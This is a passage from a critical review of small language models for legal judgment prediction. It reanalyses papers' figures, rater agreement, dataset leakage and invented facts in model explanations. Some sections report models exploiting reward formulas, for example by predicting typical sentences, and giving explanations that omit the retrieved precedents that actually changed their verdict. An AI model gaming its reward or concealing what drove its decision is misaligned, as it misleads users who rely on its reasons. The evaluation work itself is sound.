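Even that comparison contains an error. The reviewer praises the tuned answer for stating that the workers would become secured creditors, equal in rank to the others, if the company went into liquidation, but that statement does not appear in the answer. The answer describes the workers as unsecured creditors in the absence of a liquidation, and the reviewer seems to have filled in the rest from legal knowledge.

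A project page by Nigam and colleagues reports a reduction in hallucination of about 40% "as measured by expert reviews", but provides no counts, sample size or definition of a hallucination. It also gives PredEx's accuracy on the explanation task as 76.05%, which is the result of a different model, INLegalLlama.

The published ratings don't support the 40% either. The closest they come to a count of bad explanations is the number rated 1 or 2, although an explanation can be rated that low without containing anything made up. On PredEx, that number rose from 13 to 18 after tuning. On ILDC, it fell from 9 to 5 if the counts are in the right rows. The combined total was then 22 of 104 explanations before tuning and 23 after. If the ILDC counts are in the wrong rows, the total rose from 18 to 27.

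Tuning may well have reduced fabrication, because a model that copies has fewer chances to make things up. To find out, researchers would need to check each claim in the raw outputs of both versions for the same cases.

### Adding continued pretraining

INLegalLlama is Llama-2-7B, further pretrained on Indian judgments and then tuned on PredEx. Pretraining ran for 3,000 steps of 16 judgments each, so it covered only about 48,000 of the roughly 138,000 judgments collected for it. The whole job took 48 hours on a single graphics card and cost about $59.

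| Training | Accuracy with explanation | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.25% | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 3.06 |
| Instruction tuning only | 52.24% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.69 | 2.84 |
| Continued pretraining only | 50.86% | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 3.26 |
| Both (INLegalLlama) | 76.05% | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 3.54 |

The models instruction-tuned with and without the extra pretraining had nearly identical overlap scores (ROUGE and BERTScore), but their accuracies differed by 24 points and their expert ratings by 0.70. The two models would seem equally good if judged only by the overlap scores.

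Continued pretraining alone produced some very poor answers. In a labour dispute, the model gave no clear decision and then repeated "The order is upheld", numbering the repetitions 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and so on. In a tax case, it repeated the broken sentence "The firm has no in Germany". Continued pretraining probably encourages such output because it teaches a model to continue judgments, which are full of numbered paragraphs, rather than to answer a request and stop. Each repetition also makes the next one more likely.

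Its scores do not show how often this happened. On the ILDC cases, its accuracy with explanations was 53.85%. With at most 54 cases, that percentage is possible only if 13, 26, 39 or 52 were scored, so between 2 and 41 cases are missing from the score. Its macro precision was exactly half its accuracy, as happens when a model gives the same verdict every time.

The ratings are higher than these samples suggest. On PredEx, 46 of the 50 explanations from the model given only continued pretraining got a 3 or a 4, a better result than the untuned model's. Either the printed failures were unusual or the ratings were generous.

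INLegalLlama's score of 76.05% on PredEx is within the range of ordinary classifiers (74% to 78%), so a small generative model can evidently learn the task. But it scored only 52.04% when the prompt asked for a verdict without an explanation. The team attributes the difference to chain of thought. That is hard to accept because the prompts put the verdict before the explanation. The wording of the instruction may have mattered more, since the model may have learned to respond properly only when asked for both.

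Another possibility is that the model had already been trained on some of the test judgments, including their outcomes. The pretraining judgments came from the same courts and the same website as PredEx, and the paper describes no step to exclude the PredEx test cases. But memorization alone would not explain the low verdict-only score, and the model was trained on only about a third of the collection. Retesting without the overlapping cases would show how much the overlap matters.

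The sample answer from INLegalLlama also looks copied. It concerns a company's claim to possession of a coal mine, and it reproduces paragraphs 23 to 25 of the judgment, with their numbers, before breaking off mid-sentence. Most of it is the state's arguments, with phrases such as "It was urged that", and the court's own opinion comes only near the end. The team's comment praises the answer's logical organization, which the model seems to have taken from the judge.

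### Leaked outcomes, corrupted words and wrong labels

The INLegalLlama team also found faults in ILDC. Some judgments still contained their results, so a model could read the outcome instead of predicting it. A cleaning program had also corrupted ordinary words. It was meant to expand "co." to "company" and "no." to "number", but in the pattern language such programs use, a full stop matches any character unless it is marked as literal. The pattern "co." therefore matched the "con" in "concerned" and "consider", turning them into "companycerned" and "companysider".

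The same rule would change "not" to "number". The team doesn't mention this, but it would be much worse than a misspelling, because "we are not satisfied" would lose its negation. An entailment check that used the corrupted text as its premise could then give the wrong result.

Leaked outcomes raise scores by making the task easier, while corrupted words lower them by making it harder. InLegalBERT, a small classifier for Indian law, correctly predicted 82.6% of the team's own Supreme Court test cases but 71.7% of the ILDC cases. The team attributes the drop to these faults in ILDC, but does not count how many judgments each one affected. Differences in how the two datasets choose and label cases may also contribute.

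Their own dataset, NyayaAnumana, may leak outcomes too. They labelled its cases automatically by searching the last 750 words for terms such as "allowed" and "dismissed", and reversed the label if "no" or "not" appeared nearby. They describe no preprocessing step that removes those words from the classifiers' input. If the words stayed in, a classifier could get much of its roughly 90% score by relearning the search rule.

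The European data have a different problem, in that many of the non-violation labels are unreliable. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) re-examined the 2019 set of European Court of Human Rights cases. Only 382 of the 1,024 test cases labelled as non-violations were ones in which the Court had found no violation. In nearly all the others, the Court had rejected the application as inadmissible without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. Santra and colleagues seem to have used the same test set for their correctness detectors, because theirs has the same number of non-violations. If so, about a fifth of the labels behind their European results are wrong or misleading.

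### When the model sees only the facts

One way to prevent copying is to withhold the court's reasoning. TathyaNyaya did this by having law students mark the factual passages in Indian judgments, then tuning Llama-3-8B on those passages to produce FactLegalLlama. The model was right on 54.0% of 2,389 test cases, while rejecting every appeal would have scored 52.3%. The best score for XLNet, a classifier, was 60.6%. It rose to 62.0% when a 70-billion-parameter model rewrote the facts in plainer language, but that gain could be due to chance.

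Experts' average rating of the explanations nevertheless rose from 4.2 before tuning to 8.3 after it, on a scale from 1 to 10. ROUGE-1 rose only from 0.28 to 0.34, and ROUGE-2 from 0.10 to 0.11. In the PredEx result, by contrast, overlap rose sharply and the rating did not.

An average of 8.3 is surprisingly high for a model with so many wrong verdicts. Suppose 54% of the rated explanations came with a correct verdict, the same share as in the prediction test, and all of those scored 10. The rest would still need to average 6.3. So either the experts gave good marks to explanations of wrong verdicts, or the rated sample was unusually favourable. The paper doesn't give the sample size. Its two descriptions of the rating criteria also differ, since one includes completeness of reasoning and the other replaces it with clarity.

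An expert might reasonably give good marks to an explanation that reaches the wrong outcome, because the facts alone often support either side and the argument for the losing side can be sound. But a user cannot tell from such ratings whether to believe the predicted verdict.

*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* tested the effect of including more than the facts in a prompt by giving GPT-3.5 Turbo successively fuller extracts from ILDC judgments. Three legal experts rated 25 explanations for each type of input on a scale of 1 to 5. Clarity measures how coherent and understandable the reasoning is. Linking measures how well the explanation leads to the stated outcome, so of the ratings described here, it comes closest to detecting contradictions between the verdict and the reasons.

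The last column of the table gives the averages of the individual Linking ratings printed in the paper's appendix.

| Input | F1 | Clarity | Linking as reported | Linking from individual ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.70 | 3.13 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Plus statutes and precedents | 0.70 | 3.20 | 3.80 | 3.79 |
| Plus lower-court rulings | 0.72 | 3.33 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Plus lawyers' arguments | 0.74 | 3.47 | 4.00 | 4.15 |
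| Facts, "Think Step by Step" | 0.70 | 3.20 | 3.73 | 3.29 |
| Everything, "Think Step by Step" | 0.74 | 3.73 | 4.27 | 3.60 |

Adding statutes and precedents improved prediction by 1.6 points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and 2.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. It made almost no difference to GPT-3.5's predictions, which improved with the lower-court rulings and the arguments. The paper nonetheless concludes that statutes and precedents significantly improve prediction.

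All these scores, even those from facts alone, are far above FactLegalLlama's. The inputs, rather than the models, may explain the difference. An automatic classifier selected the "facts", and any sentence of the court's reasoning that it mislabelled as fact would have gone into the prompt. The outcomes leaked in ILDC could also have raised the scores.

The paper also reports that step-by-step prompting with the full input gave the best Linking score, 4.27. But the individual ratings average only 3.60, and they suggest that step-by-step prompting weakened the link between explanation and verdict with both inputs. In the appendix, however, 67 of the 75 Linking ratings for facts with step-by-step prompting are identical to the Clarity ratings. The experts may not have distinguished the two criteria, or someone may have copied the wrong table. Until the team clarifies this, the study is weak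 evidence about whether step-by-step prompting improves consistency.

### How far to trust the raters

The realistic-scenario study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70 for Linking, but the ratings in its appendix give a much lower figure, about 0.3 on average across the six inputs. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, the usual evidence that ratings are reliable, and counts only exact matches. The team may have used a version that gives credit for near misses, but the paper doesn't mention one. In the facts-only condition, two experts gave one explanation a 4 and a 5, and the third gave it a 1.

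TathyaNyaya reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 for expert ratings of its best model, which is remarkably high for exact agreement on a ten-point scale. Even if the figure is correct, it shows only that the experts gave similar marks. If raters all reward fluent legal prose, they will agree even when the law in it is made up.

Namazov and colleagues asked legal experts more specifically whether the model's reasons would justify the verdict. They trained LEGAL-BERT, a small classifier, to predict human rights violations from the facts, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then used two automatic methods to extract the passages each prediction depended on. MaRC learns which parts of the text it can blank out without changing the prediction. ISR tries several ways of scoring the words and keeps the one that finds the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

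To measure faithfulness, let *p*(*x*) be the classifier's confidence in its prediction from the full text, *p*(*r*) its confidence from the extracted passages alone, and *p*(*x* without *r*) its confidence when those passages are missing. Then

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r*))

comprehensiveness = max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*))

Adjusted for what the classifier predicts from a blank text, MaRC's scores on these measures were 0.61 and 0.78, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen passages.

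One expert marked the relevant facts in ten cases in which the Court had found a violation. A second expert read only the passages selected by the first expert and by the two methods, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether they supported a violation and whether they were enough to establish one. The ISR passages did neither in nine of the ten cases, and the MaRC passages did neither in seven. Many of the methods' passages were fragments such as "the city . 6 . on an", while the first expert had usually marked whole paragraphs.

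A text can therefore score well on faithfulness and be worthless as a legal reason. The copied paragraphs in PredEx, by contrast, are good legal reasons but may have had nothing to do with the verdict. The result comes from only ten cases, and from extracted fragments rather than written explanations, but it is a good reason to measure faithfulness and legal quality separately.

Expert time is expensive, and this small evaluation cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether open language models could replace the second expert. Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8×7B and Gemma-2-27B judged the same 30 sets of passages. When judging whether the passages were enough, Llama agreed most with the expert, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), while Gemma's kappa was −0.03, slightly worse than chance. When judging whether the passages supported a violation,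 the models had kappas from −0.23 to 0.29. Showing Llama examples of the expert's judgments lowered its agreement on both questions.

Newer models may do better, but these results don't justify letting an 8-billion-parameter model grade legal explanations without checking its grades against human ratings. The human ratings need checking too. Four experts worked out the guidelines together on 12 pilot cases, but only one person judged the final 30 sets, so we don't know how often another lawyer would have agreed.

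## Training for consistency, retrieving law and reasoning in stages

*JPO* introduces Juris Policy Optimization, which adds a check to training for whether the statute, the reasons and the outcome fit together. Instruction tuning lacks this check. Retrieval places statutes or earlier cases in the prompt, and staged reasoning splits the task into several prompts. Neither method changes the model's weights.

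### Imitation first, then reward

*JPO* used Chinese criminal judgments from 2024 to 2026. Its model reads the facts as the court stated them, then gives the applicable articles of the Criminal Law, the charge and the length of the sentence.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, writes a four-part rationale for each of 239,515 cases, covering the key facts, the statute and how the facts meet it, the charge, and the sentence. Training starts by teaching the small model to reproduce each rationale followed by the court's actual outcome.

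Reinforcement learning comes next, on another 9,691 cases. The small model now writes its own answers, several per case, and a program scores them. Training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The score, called the reward, is

reward = 0.75 × correctness + 0.0625 × completeness + 0.1875 × consistency

Correctness mostly measures how well the articles, charge and sentence match the court's. Completeness depends on whether all four parts of the rationale are present and long enough. Consistency is the average of three scores, one for each pair of neighbouring steps:

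facts to articles = (1/|A|) Σₐ P(*a* | facts)

articles to charge = Σₐ max_c D(*a*, *c*) / (2 × |A|)

charge to sentence = (1/|C|) Σ_c [ p(*s* | *c*) / max_t p(*t* | *c*) ]

Here A is the set of articles in the model's answer, C is the set of charges, and *s* is the predicted sentence. P(*a* | facts) comes from a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that estimates how probable each article is from the words in the facts. D is a table that scores each pair of article and charge 2 if the article directly governs the charge, 1 if the link is indirect and 0 if there is none. p(*s* | *c*) is a bell curve fitted to the sentences for charge *c* in the training data and cut off at the shortest and longest of those sentences.

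In one of the paper's sample cases, a man pushed his neighbour in a quarrel over drainage pipes and broke the neighbour's leg. The model predicted article 234, a charge of intentional injury and a sentence of 10 months. Suppose the classifier gives article 234 a probability of 0.90, and sentences for this charge average 14 months with a standard deviation of 8 (these numbers are invented). The facts-to-articles score is then 0.90. The articles-to-charge score is 2 / (2 × 1) = 1, because article 234 directly governs the charge. The charge-to-sentence score is exp(−(10 − 14)² / (2 × 8²)) ≈ 0.88. The average of the three scores is 0.93.

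If a second article also applies and the model cites it with a probability of 0.04 and an indirect link to the charge, the first score falls to (0.90 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.47 and the second to (2 + 1) / (2 × 2) = 0.75. The average drops to 0.70, although the answer is now more complete. The probabilities of all the articles add up to 1, so two cited articles can never average more than 0.5. Missing a secondary article is the most common error left after training (27.5% of errors). The formula may contribute to this, although few cases in the data have more than one article.

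The charge-to-sentence formula also favours typical sentences over correct ones. A model that predicted the average sentence in every injury case would score 1. The courts' own sentences would average only about 0.71 if they followed the bell curve, because most are some distance from its peak.

A more serious limitation is that all three formulas use only the final answer block, which lists the articles, the charge and the sentence. The rationale affects the reward only through the presence and length of its parts. The reward would therefore be no lower if the rationale supported a charge of theft but the answer block listed fraud.

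### Results for a 7-billion-parameter model

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on the team's own Chinese test cases, before training and after each stage. The expert rows give the share of rationale steps that three legal experts found satisfactory.

| Measure | Untuned | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article F1 | 0.618 | 0.893 | 0.937 |
| Charge F1 | 0.573 | 0.871 | 0.928 |
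| Sentence score | 0.211 | 0.422 | 0.551 |
| All four parts present | 44% | 92% | 97% |
| Chain consistency | 0.267 | 0.681 | 0.806 |
| Experts: facts | 62% | 71% | 88% |
| Experts: statute | 51% | 66% | 81% |
| Experts: charge | 49% | 59% | 77% |
| Experts: sentence | 28% | 47% | 70% |
| Correct response to an edited fact | 43% | 61% | 83% |

Chain consistency is the average of the three formulas. Part of its first jump comes from formatting, because an answer the program cannot read can score zero. The sentence score is exp(−3 × relative error). If every prediction were off by the same proportion, a score of 0.422 would mean an error of about 29%, and 0.551 about 20%.

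To isolate the effect of the consistency reward, the team trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 without it. Chain consistency fell from 0.791 to 0.682, close to the 0.678 from ordinary reinforcement learning on outcomes alone. The sentence score fell from 0.536 to 0.481, while article and charge F1 fell by only about 0.01. The reward therefore helped mainly with sentencing, where knowing the usual range for a charge is useful. The team did not repeat this comparison with the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

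### Checks outside the reward

Reinforcement learning strengthens any habit that raises the reward, including predicting typical sentences. A test that uses the same formulas as the reward then counts that habit as success. The rise in chain consistency from 0.681 to 0.806 is therefore weak evidence of better legal reasoning, and *JPO* treats it as secondary.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use rewards of this kind only temporarily. Two of their six auxiliary rewards check whether a cited statute is real and whether the conclusion agrees with it. A model could earn the first reward by citing real but irrelevant statutes. They apply one auxiliary reward at a time, drop it when accuracy on separate development cases stops improving, and restore the best version so far. On a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese cases, Qwen3-8B's average score rose from 0.641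 to 0.767 after imitation training, then to only 0.779 after reinforcement learning.

Hu and colleagues also changed the imitation stage by averaging the training loss separately over the reasoning and the answer, then combining the two averages with fixed weights. A long rationale therefore no longer outweighs a short answer because of its length. The same change might help with the short verdicts in PredEx.

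In *JPO*, article and charge F1 are better evidence than chain consistency. Like chain consistency, they are part of the reward, but the test compares them with real decisions in new cases, so the model can raise them only by predicting articles and charges more accurately. The sentence score uses the same formula as its reward. The team recalculated it with stricter and more lenient versions of the formula, and the fully trained model stayed ahead in all of them.

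The expert study is independent of the reward. Three legal experts judged each step of the rationales for 800 cases without knowing which version of the model had written them. They could probably recognize many of the untuned model's answers by their missing parts, so comparing imitation with reinforcement learning is fairer. Every step improved, and the Fleiss' kappa of 0.73 shows good agreement between the experts.

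Comparing the expert ratings with the F1 scores gives a rough measure of how often the model gave the right answer for bad reasons. These cases have about one charge each, so a charge F1 of 0.928 means the model named the right charge in about 93% of them. The experts accepted its reasoning about the charge in only 77%. So in at least 16% of cases, the charge was right but the reasoning was unsatisfactory. After training by imitation alone, the figure was at least 28%.

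The three consistency formulas had rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.71 with the experts' ratings of the corresponding steps. It is unclear whether the team pooled answers from all three versions of the model. If they did, part of the correlation arises only because the trained versions were better on both measures.

The edited-fact test also does not depend on the formulas. In each of the 500 edited cases, a model passed if its predicted article, charge or sentence changed in the legally expected direction. The pass rate rose from 43% to 61% after imitation and then to 83% after reinforcement learning, which leaves about 85 failures.

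Any shift of the sentence in the right direction apparently counts as a pass. A model whose sentences varied at random could therefore pass fairly often, and the paper reports no control that edits an irrelevant fact. A classifier that writes no reasons could also pass the test, so the result does not show that the written reasoning drives the prediction, although the team takes it as evidence of this. Testing the reasoning would require changing the rationale while keeping the facts the same.

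### Rationales written with the answer in view

The teacher model received the court's judgment before it wrote each rationale, and was prompted to explain how to deduce that result. Training on these rationales can teach the small model to justify a conclusion instead of reaching one.

The team tried two versions of the teacher's prompt. One let the teacher start from the answer, and the other required it to work forward through the four steps. After full training, the model taught with the first version had a sentence score of 0.522, not far below the other model's 0.551. But it responded correctly to only 60% of the edited facts, compared with 83% for the other model. On this test, reinforcement learning on top of poor rationales was no better than imitation of good ones.

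Even the stricter prompt contained the answer, which may have led the model to invent details in two of the paper's sample outputs. In the case of the broken leg, the model reduces the sentence because the defendant surrendered voluntarily, citing article 67 on surrender, but the printed facts mention no surrender. In the case of a man who struck a woodcutter with a sickle, the model states that the family paid 22,000 yuan in compensation, but the printed facts give no amount. Both details could come from a longer version of the facts, but otherwise they are hallucinations.

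Such rationales could arise because the facts given to the model do not always explain the sentence. A teacher that has to justify a short sentence may invent a mitigating circumstance or take one from elsewhere in the judgment. The small model would then learn to mention circumstances that it has not read. The team did not test this explanation. The consistency formulas would not detect such additions, because article 67 and the surrender appear only in the prose. The study's closest measure of hallucination is the experts' rating of the facts step, which they found unsatisfactory in 12% of cases, but an omitted fact could also cause a low rating.

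Rewarding consistency in Indian appeals would need a different method, because the outcomes "accepted" and "rejected" have no typical statute or sentence range. The checker would have to infer which side the reasons favour. Small models are unreliable at this, and reinforcement learning would push the trained model towards the checker's mistakes.

### Putting statutes and earlier cases in the prompt

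Retrieval should help most with invented law, because the model can copy a provision instead of recalling it. Choi and colleagues found that supplying the statutes lowered commercial models' hallucination rates on Japanese bar exam answers. Recall was worst for the Code of Criminal Procedure, where the models cited the least law and 41.4% of their citations were hallucinations.

*NyayaRAG* tests how additional material affects judgment prediction for the Supreme Court of India. The model is Llama-3.1-8B according to the main text and Llama-3-8B according to the appendix. The prompt contains a description of the task, two solved cases, a summary of the new case and any added law, in that order. The model then gives a verdict followed by an explanation.

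The team tried several kinds of added material, including statutes, precedents and "similar cases". The statutes and precedents are those the judgment cites, so the judge had already chosen the relevant law. Only the similar cases come from a search, in which a small model turns each of 56,387 judgments into a vector and the program picks the three closest to the case at hand.

The table shows the results for cases with a single outcome. Legal experts rated the explanations from 1 to 10.

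| Material in the prompt | Accuracy | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the judgment | 62.3% | 5.2 |
| Summary and statutes | 67.1% | 5.5 |
| Summary and cited precedents | 61.7% | 4.6 |
| Summary, statutes and precedents | 64.7% | 5.4 |
| Summary and similar cases | Unclear | 4.9 |
| Facts only | 51.1% | 4.5 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 50.6% | 3.9 |

Adding statutes to the summary raised accuracy by almost five points and raised the rating slightly. Adding precedents lowered the rating and did not improve accuracy. Adding both kinds of law to the facts alone made the explanations worse and left accuracy close to chance. The abstract nevertheless states that adding legal knowledge to the facts significantly improves both predictions and explanations.

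The accuracy for similar cases is unclear because the paper prints almost the same figures for them as for cited precedents, with the two sets of cases swapped. For the summary alone, the paper also gives an accuracy of 62.3% and a macro recall of 30.9%, a combination that is impossible with two labels. The program may have counted unusable answers as extra labels, which would also make the F1 scores misleading.

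The summaries also revealed the outcome at least sometimes, so some of the results may not be true predictions. Mixtral-8x7B wrote the summaries from the full judgments and was prompted to include the "Ruling by Present Court (Decision)". One sample explanation refers to the present court's dismissal of the appeals. If every summary had contained the ruling, however, accuracy should have been far above 62%.

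*NyayaRAG* presents retrieval as a way to reduce hallucination but does not count hallucinations or contradictions. Factual accuracy is one of the criteria for the expert ratings, but the paper reports only a combined score.

### When added material misleads the model

The appendix to *NyayaRAG* includes a faulty explanation of a case about a family property transaction in southern India. The court rejected the appeal. When the prompt included the cited precedents, the model's explanation began with the transaction but then turned to someone's right to be appointed from a selection list, which must have come from another case.

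When the prompt included both statutes and precedents, the decision was "Rejected", but the explanation began "The appeal is accepted". It then described a Supreme Court decision about transparency in elections, called it "not directly related" to the case, and repeated that the appeal was accepted. The explanation that used only the summary had none of these faults. One case can't show how often this happens, but it fits the lower ratings for prompts with precedents.

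The outcomes of precedents can also mislead a model. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested this with refund, warranty and insurance claims that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. Each prompt contained the written policy and three past cases that were near-copies of the claim, and the researchers changed only the decisions recorded for those cases.

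Changing all three recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. In an experiment where the effect was 39.0 points, an instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it only to 29.1. When a search program chose the cases from a collection with no near-copies, reversing the recorded decisions still changed the results by 15.6 points.

In one claim, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. The model approved the claim in none of six runs when the prompt included three denied cases, and in all six when the same cases were marked as approved. The sample explanation for approval was that hot water is an advertised amenity that did not work. This explanation was unfaithful because it did not mention the past decisions, although changing them had reversed the verdict.

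Yao and colleagues found that the smallest Claude model and the smallest GPT model tended to follow recorded decisions, but they found no such tendency in the largest ones. They did not test small open models or court cases. Their results still suggest that a system should check whether a retrieved precedent is relevant and correctly labelled before showing it to the model.

Retrieval may also replace one kind of error with another. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes a shift from invented citations to real documents that are out of date or incomplete. Simply checking that a cited document exists would not catch these errors.

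### Vichara: finding the ruling step by step

*Vichara* tries to stop a model from attributing a lower court's ruling or a party's argument to the present court, the one deciding the appeal. The system works in six stages:

1. A trained classifier labels each sentence as fact, argument, statute, precedent, lower-court ruling, reasoning or present-court ruling.
2. The language model reads the fact sentences and identifies the parties, the issue, what each side wants and which court is deciding.
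3. It goes through the document in segments of about 1,000 tokens and extracts "decision points". Each records an issue, who decided it, the outcome and, where available, the reasons.
4. It keeps only the present court's decision points, adds the last sentence labelled as that court's ruling, and summarizes the ruling.
5. It compares this summary with what the appellant wanted and outputs 1 or 0.
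6. It writes an explanation under five headings: facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion.

Only the sentence classifier needs training, and the later stages use prompting alone. The PredEx results below include ratings by three practising advocates on 25 explanations per model. Linking measures how well the explanation supports the predicted outcome.

| Model | Macro F1 | Clarity (1–5) | Linking (1–5) | Usefulness (1–5) |
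|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.7 | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.0 | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.5 | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 |

(The F1 for Qwen must be slightly wrong, because it is higher than the printed precision and recall allow.)

Without any tuning of the language model, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.7, far above chance and slightly above INLegalLlama's 76.0. But its accuracy was 76.9%, below the 78.2% that the RoBERTa classifier reached on the same test cases. These results don't measure forecasting, because the stages look for the court's own ruling.

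The paper does not report how these small models do on PredEx with a single prompt, so the gain from the stages is unknown. It was probably large, since Llama-3.1-8B alone predicted only about 55% of ILDC cases correctly in Santra and colleagues' experiment.

Mistral-7B had the lowest F1 but the best-rated explanations of the three small models. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest ROUGE-1 score of all four models and the lowest rating for linking. A team choosing among the small models by verdicts or word overlap would therefore miss the one whose explanations the advocates rated highest.

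The team tested which stages matter by removing them one at a time, but only with GPT-4o mini on the 56 expert-marked ILDC cases. Removing the decision points lowered the results most. Accuracy fell from 80.4% to 71.7%, or about five cases, and the linking score fell from 4.96 to 4.10 on 15 explanations. The paper reports a loss of nearly 11 points in F1, but its starting figure of 81.25 is the precision from another table. With the correct F1 of 80.3, the loss is 9.4 points.

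Splitting the task into stages can also pass errors from one stage to the next. In the paper's worked example, the State of Maharashtra asks the Supreme Court to review its earlier judgment on the taxation of timber. GPT-4o mini lists "the Court" as the respondent. It also keeps the 1969 dismissal as a decision of the present court, because the filter separates decisions by different courts but not successive decisions by the same court. The final prediction is correct despite these errors.

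The last two stages can produce a verdict and reasons that contradict each other. If stage 5 misreads a ruling for the appellant as a dismissal, stage 6 receives both the favourable ruling and the label "dismissed", so the model must either contradict the label or misstate the ruling. The paper does not report how often either happens. The closest measure is the linking rating, whose lowest score covers explanations that are highly inconsistent with the outcome, but several explanations could have received that score even with an average of 3.77. The paper does not measure invented facts or law.

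### GLARE: comparing similar charges

*GLARE* (Yang, Deng and Dou, 2025) combines retrieval with staged reasoning for Chinese criminal cases, to stop models from settling on the most obvious charge without considering similar ones. The model first proposes charges. A program then adds others that are close in meaning or often occur alongside them, and retrieves five earlier cases, each with a written argument for why one charge fits and the others do not. The model then works through the candidates, searching the web when it needs a legal distinction, such as the difference between negligent homicide and causing a workplace accident.

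The experiments used only 32-billion-parameter models, so the results may not hold at 7 or 8 billion. On 1,000 test cases from CAIL2018, Qwen2.5-32B named the right charge 74.5% of the time on its own, 88.5% with five ordinary precedents in the prompt, and 89.8% with the full system. Most of the gain came from plain retrieval. The system helped more with rare and easily confused charges, where QwQ-32B, a model trained for reasoning, rose from 84.6% with ordinary precedents to 90.7% with the full system.

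Removing either the extra charges or the web search lowered QwQ-32B's overall accuracy by 0.1 points, or one case in 1,000. Removing the precedents lowered it from 89.7% to 80.0%, which is below the 82.5% the model reached on its own. Search-o1, a general web-search system, also scored slightly lower than the model on its own, at 81.8%. Yang and colleagues blame irrelevant search results, but a difference of seven cases could be chance.

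The arguments attached to the precedents have the same weakness as the *JPO* rationales, because a model wrote them after being given the correct charge. Yang and colleagues expect their structured reasoning to reduce hallucinations, but they tested only charges and articles, not the explanations.

Small models may also gain less from retrieved cases than large ones. Shui, Cao and colleagues (2023) found in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Legal Judgment Prediction* that a search system alone could beat a language model that used its results, because the weaker models gained so little from them. Current small models are better, but a team should still compare its system with a baseline that copies the outcome of the most similar earlier case.

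### What each method targets and costs

| Method | Error it targets | Cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JPO* | Articles, charge and sentence that do not fit together | Rationales for about 240,000 cases and, for a 3-billion-parameter model, 53 GPU-hours of training | Invented facts, and prose that contradicts the answer |
| *NyayaRAG* | Missing or invented law | A larger model for summaries, a search index and longer prompts | Contradictions, and misuse of real authorities |
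| *Vichara* | Rulings attributed to the wrong court, and unstructured explanations | About nine model calls for an average PredEx judgment | Errors from earlier stages, and conflicts between ruling and label |
| *GLARE* | Confusion between similar charges | A 32-billion-parameter model, about five rounds of reasoning per case, and web access | Faults in the explanation |

None of the four studies counted hallucinations or contradictions before and after applying its method. Their accuracy figures are not comparable because naming a charge from stated facts is a different task from finding the result of an appeal in a judgment.

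Retrieval is the most direct remedy for invented statutes and the easiest to combine with a lookup of every citation. The results from India support adding statutes first, and precedents only after a check for relevance. The most promising way to prevent contradictions between verdict and reasons is to derive the verdict from a written summary of the ruling, as *Vichara* does in stage 5, and then check the finished explanation against both. Declining to answer would remove a doubtful verdict together with its explanation, but fewer cases would get a prediction.

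*JPO* provides the best evidence that an explanation method changed how a small model responds to facts. Its method is also the hardest to transfer, because it needs a large set of labelled cases and formulas suited to the area of law. Even in Chinese criminal law, its charge F1 fell from 0.928 to 0.724 on cases with several defendants, which its training data did not include.

Only *Vichara* reports repeated runs, five for each model, so instability remains almost unexamined. Its F1 on PredEx varied by about half a point, but this does not show how many individual verdicts changed. On the 56 ILDC cases, it reports standard deviations below 0.5 points, which are too small to be right. One case is worth 1.8 points, and each average equals a whole number of correct cases, so any variation between the five runs would give a standard deviation above one point.
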